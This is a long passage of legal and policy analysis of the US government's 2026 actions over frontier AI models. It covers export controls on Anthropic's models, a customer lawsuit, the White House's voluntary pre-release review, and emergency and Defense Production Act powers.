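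The difficulty with using this section is procedural. It applies to technologies that the government has identified as emerging, and the statute sets out an identification process that involves other agencies and public notice. On 18 June, members of the House of Representatives wrote to Commerce to ask whether it had followed that process and, if not, what allowed it to skip the process (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, partly answered at a congressional hearing in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one.

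Kessler may have meant that an interim control can come before the review. That reading has some merit, because an emergency measure is of little use if it has to wait for a long consultation. But it would let Commerce, acting alone, declare almost any new technology "emerging" and restrict it, so the identification process would protect nobody. He may instead have meant the second ground, which requires no such process, but then the order's worldwide reach has to rest on a provision about particular countries.

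Section 744.22(b) applies only to military-intelligence users and purposes in a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Reuters reported that Lutnick's letter cited a fear of such use. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities give that fear a factual basis. But the order also applied to a Canadian programmer, a British government researcher and most of Anthropic's foreign staff. Harvard Law Review points out that the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve. Mayer Brown calls a worldwide requirement on this ground unprecedented.

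Commerce's best defence of the order is probably the risk of diversion, in which an item sold to a harmless customer ends up with a dangerous one. A Chinese intelligence officer could pretend to be in Toronto, or pay someone there to pass on the answers, and Anthropic could not have detected this reliably. An order limited to the listed countries would therefore have been easy to evade. The second letter mentions "diversion risks", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), so officials seem to have considered this problem.

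However, the officer could just as easily pay someone in Chicago, and the order left Americans free to use the models. The argument also makes the list of countries pointless. Almost anything sold online could reach a Chinese user through a third country, so if that possibility is enough, BIS could use a provision about a few military-intelligence services to control trade with everyone. Commerce would need evidence that these particular models were likely to be diverted, and it has published none. The House members asked for the technical evaluations behind the decision, the names of those who took part in them, and whether unrestricted models, including open-weight ones, had the same abilities.

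The case for restricting Mythos 5 was weaker still. The Amazon researchers had bypassed safeguards on Fable 5. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards to bypass, but only partners chosen by Anthropic could use it, so the researchers' finding gave little new reason to expect it to reach a foreign intelligence service. Two weeks later, Commerce exempted a list of these partners, including their foreign employees, which weakens any argument that the restriction was needed because some partners employ foreigners or might be hacked.

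### The Legion LegalTech lawsuit

Anthropic never challenged the order in court, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, a company in San Jose, California, uses Anthropic's models to build drafting and case-management tools for lawyers. Some of its software developers are Canadians who work from Canada. On 23 June it filed *Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*, No. 1:26-cv-02225, in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. It asked the court to vacate the order and planned to seek a preliminary injunction, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

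According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion alleged that the order went beyond what three statutes allow, the first being ECRA. Harvard Law Review describes the ECRA argument as the familiar one that using a model in the cloud is not a release of technology under the Act or its regulations.

The second was the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets the president block foreign transactions in a declared emergency. IEEPA does not allow controls on "informational materials", and Legion argued that the models count as such materials. Since Lutnick's letter did not rely on IEEPA, this argument would have mattered mainly if the government had later invoked that law.

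The third was the Administrative Procedure Act, which sets general rules for how agencies make decisions and how courts review them. Legion faced an obstacle here because ECRA exempts most decisions made under it from those rules.

Legion also had to show that the order harmed it and that the harm was urgent. It said that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5. It called the loss of the model "immediate, irreparable, and existential", arguing that a company cannot regain the competitive position it loses during a suspension. The loss was immediate, but "existential" seems overstated, because the order left Anthropic's older models available and Fable 5 had been on the market for only three days.

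Commerce lifted the restrictions a week after Legion sued, and Legion dropped the case, so the court never had to decide it. Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion, reported this at the end of July in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

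HSF Kramer suggests that other companies may also do better by negotiating than by suing. Negotiation was probably faster for Anthropic than a lawsuit would have been, but it left Commerce's claim of authority untested, and nothing in the settlement prevents the department from sending a similar letter about another model.

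## Review before release: the voluntary framework and its pressure

Ten days before Commerce wrote to Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to show their most capable models to the government before giving them to other outside organisations. According to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026), the White House had been about to sign a nearly identical draft in late May and had already invited AI executives, but abruptly postponed. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the order was held up for weeks by infighting over how restrictive and how mandatory the programme should be. The final version was voluntary, but the export order gave developers good reason to wonder what would happen if they declined.

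### What the executive order provides

Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), applies to "covered frontier models", which are models whose "advanced cyber capabilities" pass a certain threshold. Other dangers don't count, so being unusually good at helping people make biological weapons would not bring a model under the order.

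After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Pentagon, decides which models are covered. The tests are classified. The threshold is also classified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), though officials can share it with developers "as appropriate". A developer that hasn't been told the threshold has to ask whether a new model is covered.

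If the answer is yes, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. These partners get the model before the public does, partly so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

Under the order's text, the 30-day period ends when the trusted partners get the model, and nothing limits how long they can have it before public release. A developer that followed every step could therefore wait well over 30 days to launch. Press reports, including *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), instead describe the 30 days as a period before public release.

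The order defines neither "access" nor "trusted partner". Access could mean an ordinary account, a version of the model without its safeguards, or even the weights. In August it was still unclear whether a foreign government could qualify as a trusted partner, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). A separate section of the order directs the Department of Homeland Security to help operators of critical infrastructure get covered models where appropriate, and gives rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples.

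Finally, the order bars officials from reading its section on frontier models as authorising a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". They cannot use that section as the legal basis for a licence, but they keep their powers under other laws, which another clause expressly preserves. Commerce therefore did not break the order when it imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic's models ten days later, although it did depart from the order's spirit.

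The order also gives companies no rights they can enforce in court. If a review took 45 days, the developer could not use the order to hold the government to 30 days.

### GPT-5.6: from preview to launch

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through a similar process while officials were still designing the framework. A source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic shut down its two models. On 24 June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed GPT-5.6 with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it. The White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy asked OpenAI to limit the launch to a small group of partners. Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release.

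The source said officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's own results partly support this. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that Sol, the most powerful of the three GPT-5.6 models, was competitive with Mythos Preview on one test of finding and exploiting software flaws, while producing about a third as much text. But in OpenAI's tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack without putting together a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI therefore rated it below "Critical" on the company's own scale of cyber risk.

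The limited preview began on 26 June with about 20 partners, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*. Accounts differ on how much control officials had over the list. OpenAI said publicly only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. McNeal (2026), in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*, repeated a report from The Information that Altman told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". Altman's version is much closer to licensing, because OpenAI would need officials to approve its customers rather than just telling officials who they are.

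According to OpenAI's *A preview of GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna*, only organisations with an OpenAI account representative could take part, there was no application form or waiting list, and the models were not available in ChatGPT. Even members of Trusted Access for Cyber, OpenAI's existing programme for security work, did not get access automatically.

OpenAI argued that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it "keeps the best tools from users", including the people who defend networks. It complied with the request because it thought this was the best way to reach a broad release within weeks.

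During the preview, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran further tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July, a source told Axios that the administration had cleared OpenAI to proceed (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026). OpenAI released the models broadly on 9 July (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026), 13 days after the preview began.

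Altman said that day that OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks with Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*). He supported government testing as long as the process was "understandable, fair and quick". He did not say what the changes were, so outsiders can't easily judge whether the delay made the models safer.

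### The unpublished framework

On 3 August the White House announced that it had completed the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft. On 4 August officials briefed staff from a wider group of companies, which according to Forlini included Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller ones. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the framework would probably resemble the evaluations already under way.

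The administration did not plan to publish the voluntary framework. The executive order classifies the tests but not the framework, but a White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision "baffling" and objected to regulating such an important technology through "secret, voluntary rules".

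A reasonable argument for keeping the tests secret is that a developer that knew the questions could tune a model to score just under the threshold, and an attacker might learn which abilities worry the NSA most. But this argument doesn't seem to apply to the rules on who can be a trusted partner, or on how officials must protect a company's trade secrets.

The secrecy mostly hurts companies outside the process, which may have to decide whether to join without seeing the terms. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, complained that outsiders would not learn which companies were covered, what criteria officials used or who got early access. Smaller labs were also unhappy, and Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that critics warned the government might be quietly deciding who gets a head start.

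Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that by September a coalition of left- and right-wing groups was asking for the framework to be published, and that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. This omission is awkward because an open-weight release is irreversible, which makes prior review more important for these developers than for any others. Officials did discuss open-source models at the August briefing, which was attended by Nvidia, a supporter of such models.

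Outsiders have lost another source of information. In June, administration officials told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to pause its public reports on models while the government carried out the executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

The framework was still unpublished when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* on 10 September, and no public text is known as of early December 2026.

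### Releases since August

The first big test was GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched on 3 September. Astra was the company's first model to reach its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Such a model can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

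OpenAI had slowed the release to add safety testing after concluding that Astra might reach this level. It first offered the model to a limited set of organisations. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) describes this step as a way to let businesses fix vulnerabilities. Paying ChatGPT customers and software developers were due to get the model within days, but its strongest cyber capabilities remained limited to a small group of trusted testers.

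The Astra launch looks a lot like the GPT-5.6 launch, except that OpenAI attributed the delay to its own assessment. It's unclear what part the August framework played. Officials may have reviewed Astra before the launch, as envisaged in the executive order, or OpenAI may have chosen a staged release that it expected them to accept. Without a published framework, an outsider would have trouble telling which happened.

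The White House has added a second voluntary arrangement. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with it (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The companies promised stronger internal controls and independent audits, and a board-level committee at each will review progress. The administration announced no means of enforcing the accord, and Trump called it "morally binding" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono 2026), published on Cato's website, welcomed the accord as in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation.

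The accord relies on company controls and outside auditors, and doesn't require officials to approve a launch. This is some evidence that the administration doesn't want a full licensing system. But the accord didn't cancel the June order or Commerce's export powers.

### The case for an early look

A model that finds software flaws is useful to both attackers and defenders. If everyone can buy it on the same day, attackers have an advantage, because they need only one flaw they can exploit, while defenders have to write a fix, test it and install it on every affected machine. Giving defenders access a few weeks early could therefore prevent a lot of damage, especially at a small hospital or water company with hardly any security staff.

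The executive order also sets up a clearinghouse in which the government, AI companies and infrastructure operators can coordinate their searches for flaws, confirm what they find and distribute fixes. The government is well placed to help because it deals with operators in every sector and has intelligence about attackers that no AI company has. RUSI is critical of the secrecy but accepts that there are reasonable arguments for graded access, such as the ability to vet the experts who use a model and control the environment they use it in.

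GPT-5.6 is not a very encouraging example, however, because the organisations given early access were about 20 with OpenAI account representatives, probably including few rural hospitals. If the government takes its full 30 days, hospitals and banks must wait that long too, unless officials pass on what they find. The NSA might also prefer to leave some flaws unrepaired, because it breaks into foreign networks. The executive order calls for limits on how the government may use a developer's model, but leaves the details to the framework.

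### Is it licensing in all but name?

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created one. It says the administration now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it, without explicit authority from Congress. It sees the export order against Anthropic as the implicit threat behind every later request.

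The think tank worries most about abuse. It imagines officials making the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election while refusing the Democrats the same status, or holding back one company's model to help a rival in which the president's family has invested. It offers no evidence that either has happened, but argues that such abuse could happen in secret. It also accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure and judicial review.

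The administration denies that it approves model releases. When Axios reported that GPT-5.6 had received a green light, a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". The official added that any testing or meetings were voluntary.

Review is legally voluntary. The executive order contains no penalty for a developer that declines it, and as of early December 2026 no federal statute requires it, though several proposals in Congress would. A company could launch a covered model without telling anyone in government and would not violate the order.

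But Commerce could end the launch by sending an is-informed letter, and ignoring that can bring civil and criminal penalties. The letter would rest on the same doubtful reading of export law as the one sent to Anthropic, so the company might well win in court, though perhaps only after months of lost sales.

Companies also face gentler pressures. RUSI points out that giving the government early access can help a company win contracts, and that being a trusted partner may be commercially valuable. Because there is no shared standard, each company negotiates alone, which makes a request harder to resist than if the whole industry faced the same published rule.

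It's difficult to say how much the threat influenced OpenAI. The Center for American Progress is certain that the company took note of what had happened to Anthropic, but OpenAI was reportedly cooperating before the export order. However, showing officials a model is a much smaller concession than withholding it from nearly all customers. OpenAI agreed to withhold its model only after Anthropic's shutdown, and said openly that it disliked the arrangement.

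Anthropic's case doesn't fully fit the licensing theory. The company let the government test Fable 5 before the launch, but Commerce restricted the model anyway, reportedly because Anthropic would not fix or withdraw it. Developers therefore seem to risk more by refusing officials' later requests than by skipping the review, and taking part in the review does not protect them if they refuse.

A real licensing system would be better for developers in this respect. They would normally know the standard in advance, get a decision they could appeal, and be able to rely on a licence once they had it. OpenAI had none of these protections. If the White House is right that it never granted permission for GPT-5.6, OpenAI had no permission to rely on, and officials could have raised new objections the day after the launch.

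## Emergency powers: blocking transactions, imposing secrecy and compelling supply

If a court rejected Commerce's view that using a model over the internet counts as an export, the government would need a different law to cut off foreign users. The most likely choice is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), the basis for most US economic sanctions. Two older laws let officials keep some inventions and nuclear information secret, and the Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA) lets the president make companies supply the government. Congress passed all of these laws long before general-purpose AI models were sold, and none fits them well.

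### Blocking foreign transactions

The president can use IEEPA only after declaring a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to US national security, foreign policy or the economy. The threat must come wholly or substantially from abroad. Presidents have declared dozens of these emergencies, and courts seldom question them. An emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it. Congress can end one sooner by joint resolution, but the president can veto the resolution.

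For Fable 5, the government could have cited the risk that foreign hackers and intelligence services might use the model, and a court would probably have accepted that as a foreign threat. IEEPA would be a poor basis for restricting a model if the concern were that American criminals might misuse it or that its developer might lose control of it.

During the emergency, the president can block or prohibit transactions involving any property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The president normally sets out the ban in an executive order, and the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), or sometimes the Commerce Department, works out the details. Anyone who wilfully breaks the rules can be imprisoned for up to 20 years.

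Treasury's sanctions rules count contracts and services as property, so a foreign customer's subscription to a model could qualify. The government would not have to show that the developer had exported or released anything. Harvard Law Review notes that OFAC's sanctions on Russia already cover certain "cloud-based services", which BIS has long treated as outside its own rules. But the sanctions rules do not cover a sale by an American developer to an American customer if no foreigner has an interest in it.

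OFAC also has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter, according to Harvard Law Review. The administration would therefore probably have to publish an order, which would at least show other developers what it had banned and why.

### The exemption for informational materials

The main obstacle is the Berman Amendment of 1988, now 50 U.S.C. 1702(b)(3), which bars the president from using IEEPA to regulate or prohibit, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of "information or informational materials". The statute's examples include publications, films, photographs, compact discs and news feeds. In 1994 Congress broadened the exemption to cover any format and any means of transmission.

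According to the Harvard Law Review, Legion LegalTech's claim that Anthropic's models are informational materials is at least arguable. Most of a model's output to users is text, and its weights are also information, in the sense that they are a very long list of numbers.

The government would reply that Treasury has always limited the exemption to materials that fully exist at the time of the transaction. An American publisher can sell a finished book to a customer in a sanctioned country, but can't necessarily write one to order. An API customer is paying for answers that the model hasn't written yet, so on Treasury's reading the exemption would not cover them. The exemption more plausibly covers weights posted for anyone to download, since the file is complete. But Treasury's rules for Iran withhold the exemption from software subject to the EAR. Treasury's requirement that materials already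 exist does not appear in the text of the Berman Amendment, however, and judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute.

The amendment makes exceptions for material covered by the espionage laws and for some exports that the government controlled under an older export statute. If BIS first placed a model under national security controls, the government could argue that the exemption no longer applied. But it could then rely on export law and would have less need for IEEPA.

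### The 2020 app bans

Courts have tested the exemption on software once, when President Trump tried to ban the Chinese-owned video app TikTok and messaging app WeChat. In August 2020 he issued orders against both under IEEPA, citing the risk that China's government would obtain Americans' data. Commerce then listed the transactions it would prohibit, such as offering the apps in an app store or hosting their data.

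In *TikTok Inc. v. Trump*, a federal judge in Washington, D.C., blocked the app-store ban on 27 September 2020, hours before it was due to take effect. The government argued that it was regulating business services, not the videos. The judge replied that the statute also rules out indirect regulation, and that banning the services would stop Americans from exchanging videos and other informational materials with people abroad. The government also invoked the exception for espionage, but the judge found it implausible that the exception covered the sort of thing people post on TikTok. In December he blocked the remaining prohibitions and added that Commerce had failed to consider obvious alternatives to a ban.

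A judge in Pennsylvania reached the same conclusion about the exemption in October, in *Marland v. Trump*, a case brought by three people who made their living from TikTok videos. In *U.S. WeChat Users Alliance v. Trump*, a judge in San Francisco also blocked the WeChat ban, but because it raised serious First Amendment questions, so the case offers little guidance on how far IEEPA extends.

The TikTok rulings would help an AI developer if its model's output was itself exempt, because the government could not get around the exemption by banning payments or server hosting for the model. But the rulings don't establish that a model's output is exempt. TikTok's users made videos and sent them to each other, which is close to what Congress had in mind in 1988, whereas a chatbot produces its answers on request. An answer containing a working cyberattack also looks more like a tool than a film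 or a news feed. The rulings were all preliminary decisions by trial judges, and President Biden revoked the orders in June 2021, before any appeals court had decided the question.

### The tariff ruling

On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. The administration had relied on the president's power to "regulate" imports. The majority held that this did not include the power to tax them, a power that the statute never mentions and that Congress normally grants explicitly.

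A ban on foreign access to a model would be easier to defend in court than the tariffs were, because IEEPA expressly mentions prohibiting transactions and exports. The tariff ruling would matter more if the administration tried something less direct, such as charging developers a fee for each foreign customer. Some officials might also want to threaten a ban to make a developer change how it trains its models for everyone. IEEPA lists no power over how American companies design their products, and after the tariff ruling a judge is less likely to find one in a general word like "regulate".

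Three of the six justices in the majority also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authorization from Congress before the executive claims a power of vast economic or political significance. The other three thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. A worldwide cut-off of one of the most widely used American technologies could well raise a major question, but no majority opinion has applied the doctrine to IEEPA.

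### The order on communications technology

The administration could also try to use the national emergency Trump declared in May 2019 in Executive Order 13873, which deals with foreign adversaries exploiting weaknesses in American information and communications technology. The TikTok and WeChat bans relied on that emergency. Harvard Law Review concludes that it would be an even weaker legal basis for limiting access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 than the export-control theory.

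The main reason is that the order addresses technology coming into the United States. Commerce can prohibit Americans from acquiring, importing, installing or using a product if its designer, maker or supplier is under the control or jurisdiction of a foreign adversary and the product poses a serious risk. Commerce used this power in 2024 to ban sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky, and it could plausibly do the same to a Chinese AI service. But Anthropic is an American supplier, and the worry in June was foreigners using its product. The order also requires a link to a foreign adversary, which would exclude most people covered by a worldwide ban.

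The emergency that President Obama declared in 2015 in response to cyberattacks from abroad fits better. In January 2021, Trump relied on it to order Commerce to make American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities. Commerce proposed rules in 2024 that would also have made these companies report foreign customers who trained large AI models. It did not finish the rules before the Biden administration ended, but the proposal shows how IEEPA could apply to services that Americans sell to foreigners online. Similar rules could also help a developer tell its foreign customers from its American ones, which Anthropic could not do in June. If no existing emergency is suitable, the president can declare a new one. The Berman Amendment would apply whichever emergency the president used.

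### Secrecy laws

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the US patent office can withhold a patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret when a defence agency concludes that publication would harm national security. The order lasts up to a year, and the office can renew it for as long as the agency wants. Inventors can claim compensation for complying, and they risk prison if they don't. Several thousand orders are in force.

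The patent office learns about an invention when someone applies for a patent. Developers don't apply for patents on weights, which they usually protect as trade secrets, so the office has nothing to review. A secrecy order might cover a new training technique if the developer tried to patent it, but the order would not stop the company from selling a model that customers could use without learning the technique.

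The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 restricts data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, on the production of the special nuclear material they need, and on the use of that material to produce energy. The restriction doesn't depend on an application and applies from the moment the information exists, even if a private person worked it out without access to government secrets. In 1979 the government used the Act to get a court order temporarily stopping a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere.

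If a model produced a real bomb design that the government had not declassified, the answer could be restricted data even though no human wrote it. That might justify an order to block such answers. It's much harder to argue that the whole model is data about nuclear weapons, because nearly everything it does is unrelated to them. The Act also does not cover cyberattacks, which were the government's concern in June.

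### How the Defense Production Act works

In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026) infers that Hegseth's February threat to use the DPA against Anthropic referred to Title I, which contains the Act's main powers of compulsion.

Title I lets the president give priority to any contract or order that the president considers "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". Under Commerce's regulations, an agency such as the Pentagon marks an order with a priority rating, and the supplier must deliver it ahead of unrated orders if they conflict. Rated orders are routine in defence procurement, including for software and IT services.

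Title I also includes powers to make a company accept a contract and to "allocate materials, services, and facilities". The allocation power is broader, because the president can decide how, to what extent and on what conditions to allocate these resources. During the Korean War the government used it to divide aluminium and copper between military and civilian factories. It has seldom used the power since, although the Trump and Biden administrations both redirected medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic. Rozenshtein quotes James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, as calling the wording the sort of thing executive branch lawyers put in a bill "when no one is watching".

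Under 15 C.F.R. 700.13(c), a company may refuse a rated order if the buyer won't meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment", or if the order is for an item it does not supply or a service it does not perform. It may also refuse to sell something that it makes only for its own use and has not sold for two years. However, Commerce can override all of these grounds. Wilfully disobeying a valid order is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison. The fine is trivial for a frontier developer, but the prospect of prison may matter to its executives. A company that breaks another contract because it obeyed the government is not liable for damages.

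The government can't use the DPA to take a model outright. The original Act included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog.

Copying a model's weights costs almost nothing, but the computing capacity needed to run the model is often scarce. If the president used the allocation power to direct most of a developer's capacity to the military, other customers would get slower service or none. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) says the president must find that a material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government could not otherwise get enough without seriously disrupting the civilian market. It presents these findings as conditions on Title I powers generally, but the statute requires them only when the president wants to control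 general distribution in the civilian market, not for an ordinary rated order.

### Demands for information

Title VII of the DPA lets the government collect information from companies, and the government has already used this power on AI developers. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, told Commerce to require reports from companies developing the most powerful models. The companies had to describe their training runs, say who held the model weights and how they were protected, and give the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model do harmful things. For most models, the reporting threshold was 10^26 computing operations used in training.

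Commerce collected some of this information directly, and in September 2024 BIS proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports. BIS never finalised the rule, and Trump revoked the executive order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

The argument for using Title VII was that the government can't judge what industry could contribute to national defence, or what might threaten it, without knowing what the leading models can do. Critics, many of them Republicans, called it overreach. Officials usually use the power to survey factories and suppliers, which is quite different from requiring reports of safety tests. No court ruled on whether this use of Title VII was lawful.

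A future administration could use Title VII to make part of today's voluntary review compulsory. The statute lets the government inspect a company's records and property and ask it written questions, so officials might argue that they can examine a model directly. They could not use this power to delay the launch during the examination, but they might send an export-control letter based on what they learned.

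### Whether the Act is in force

Most of the DPA is temporary. The temporary provisions lapsed in October and November 2025, and Congress then extended them to 30 January 2026 and later to 30 September. The latest extension, in a spending bill (Congressional Record, 2026), moves the expiry date to 11 December 2026. The president signed the bill on 2 September, according to *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11* (Smith, 2026).

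As of early December 2026, the Act is in force but will expire within days unless Congress extends it again. Trump invoked it as recently as October to increase oil production, as Jeyaretnam (2026) reported in *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production*.

If the Act lapses, agencies can't issue new rated contracts or add a rating to an existing one. During the 2025 lapse, the law firm Haynes Boone said that agencies could arguably still place rated orders under contracts that already had a rating. A few provisions never expire, including the one that protects companies from liability for obeying an order. A lapse would make it much harder for the government to impose a new demand on a developer, but probably not for long, because the Pentagon uses the system constantly and Congress has renewed the Act more than 50 times.

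Congress may also narrow Title I. A House committee voted 41 to 0 in April 2026 for the DPA Modernization Act, which would extend the law to 2031 but let the president use Title I only for a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. The Congressional Research Service found no companion bill in the Senate as of August. The new limit may do little to constrain the president, because declaring a national emergency is easy and the government could argue that an existing emergency over cyberattacks or foreign adversaries covers its demand. An amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would limit control of civilian distribution to one year, with a possible extension of up to 180 days, but it has not become law.

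### Delivering an existing model first

If the Pentagon ordered a model that a developer already sells and wanted to be served before other customers, it would be using Title I for its intended purpose. The developer would process the military's requests first when its servers were busy, or install the model on a government system before finishing work for a bank. Rozenshtein calls this authority well established, and the 2023 reporting rule makes it harder for a developer to argue that the DPA doesn't apply to AI.

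The developer has a better argument if it has not put the model on the market. An order for a model that exists only for internal research would be for an item the company doesn't supply, and perhaps also for one it makes only for its own use. A restricted model like Mythos Preview is a harder case. The government would say the company plainly supplies it. Anthropic could reply that it supplies the model only to vetted partners for defensive work, and that an order for another purpose is for a different service.

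Priority would also have done little to settle the February dispute. Anthropic was already willingly selling to the Pentagon, but the Pentagon wanted different terms, and being served before other customers does not change the terms of sale.

### Delivering it without contractual limits

The Pentagon could instead demand the same model without the developer's restrictions on its use. It would argue that the weights and capabilities stay the same and only the contract changes. Findings by the US District Court for the Northern District of California support this argument. The court found that Anthropic's limits on military use were purely contractual, and that the Pentagon's version already had fewer restrictions than the commercial one, allowing, for example, offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The government might argue that if relaxing those terms did not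 create a new product, dropping two more would not either.

The allocation power also helps the government, because the president may allocate services "upon such conditions" as the president considers necessary. Read literally, this could include requiring that the Pentagon be allowed to use the model for any lawful purpose.

Anthropic would argue that its limits are part of the service, and that no customer can buy Claude without them. The court found that Anthropic's policy for the military had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That makes the two limits look like "regularly established terms of sale", which a company may normally insist on. Commerce's regulations also forbid suppliers from giving rated orders worse terms than comparable unrated orders. This rule seems to entitle the government to the same terms as other customers, but not obviously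 to better ones.

The history of the Defense Production Act also supports Anthropic's position. Dodge, an expert quoted in Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*, said the government had never used the Act to dictate a company's terms of service. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim objected in the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren, Kim Statement on Reports Secretary Hegseth May Use DPA* that Congress meant the Act to mobilise industry in emergencies.

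Rozenshtein reports that Charlie Bullock, who has studied how the DPA applies to AI, considers neither side's argument "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation language arguably favours the government. That seems right if a court reads "conditions" in isolation, but the power is to allocate, which normally means deciding who gets how much of something. A judge could reasonably conclude that the conditions must serve that purpose, and that rewriting the terms between a willing seller and its customer is not allocation. The grounds for refusal in the regulations are a weaker defence than they look, because Commerce can set them aside.

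It's also unclear how much the Pentagon would gain from an order in practice. Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing its limits, so an order would mainly remove the risk of a contract dispute and oblige the company to keep supplying new versions. The model might still refuse some requests, because the behaviour it learned in training is separate from the contractual limits.

### Retraining it to remove refusals

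Third, the government could demand that the developer retrain the model so that it no longer refuses. This looks much more like an order for a new product, and the government's case depends on whether it can compel one under the DPA.

Some agencies, including the Federal Emergency Management Agency, believe the Defense Production Act can compel companies to supply products they do not normally make. The Act's definition of "services" includes the development of critical technology items, which could cover retraining a model. A partial precedent dates from March 2020, when Trump directed officials to order ventilators from General Motors under the Act. The company did not normally make ventilators, but it had already begun preparing to do so. It never challenged the order, so no court ruled on it.

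The government could add that adjusting a model's refusals for a government customer is a service Anthropic already performs. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users. When the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

But a company that adapts its product for one customer's legitimate needs hasn't offered to remove any safeguard on request. Baker argues that any congressional intent to make companies supply things they don't ordinarily supply "ought to be clearly stated in the law". Commerce's regulation supports this reading, because by default it lets a company refuse such an order. The major questions doctrine may also help, although the tariff case is weaker support than it first appears because only three justices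 relied on the doctrine.

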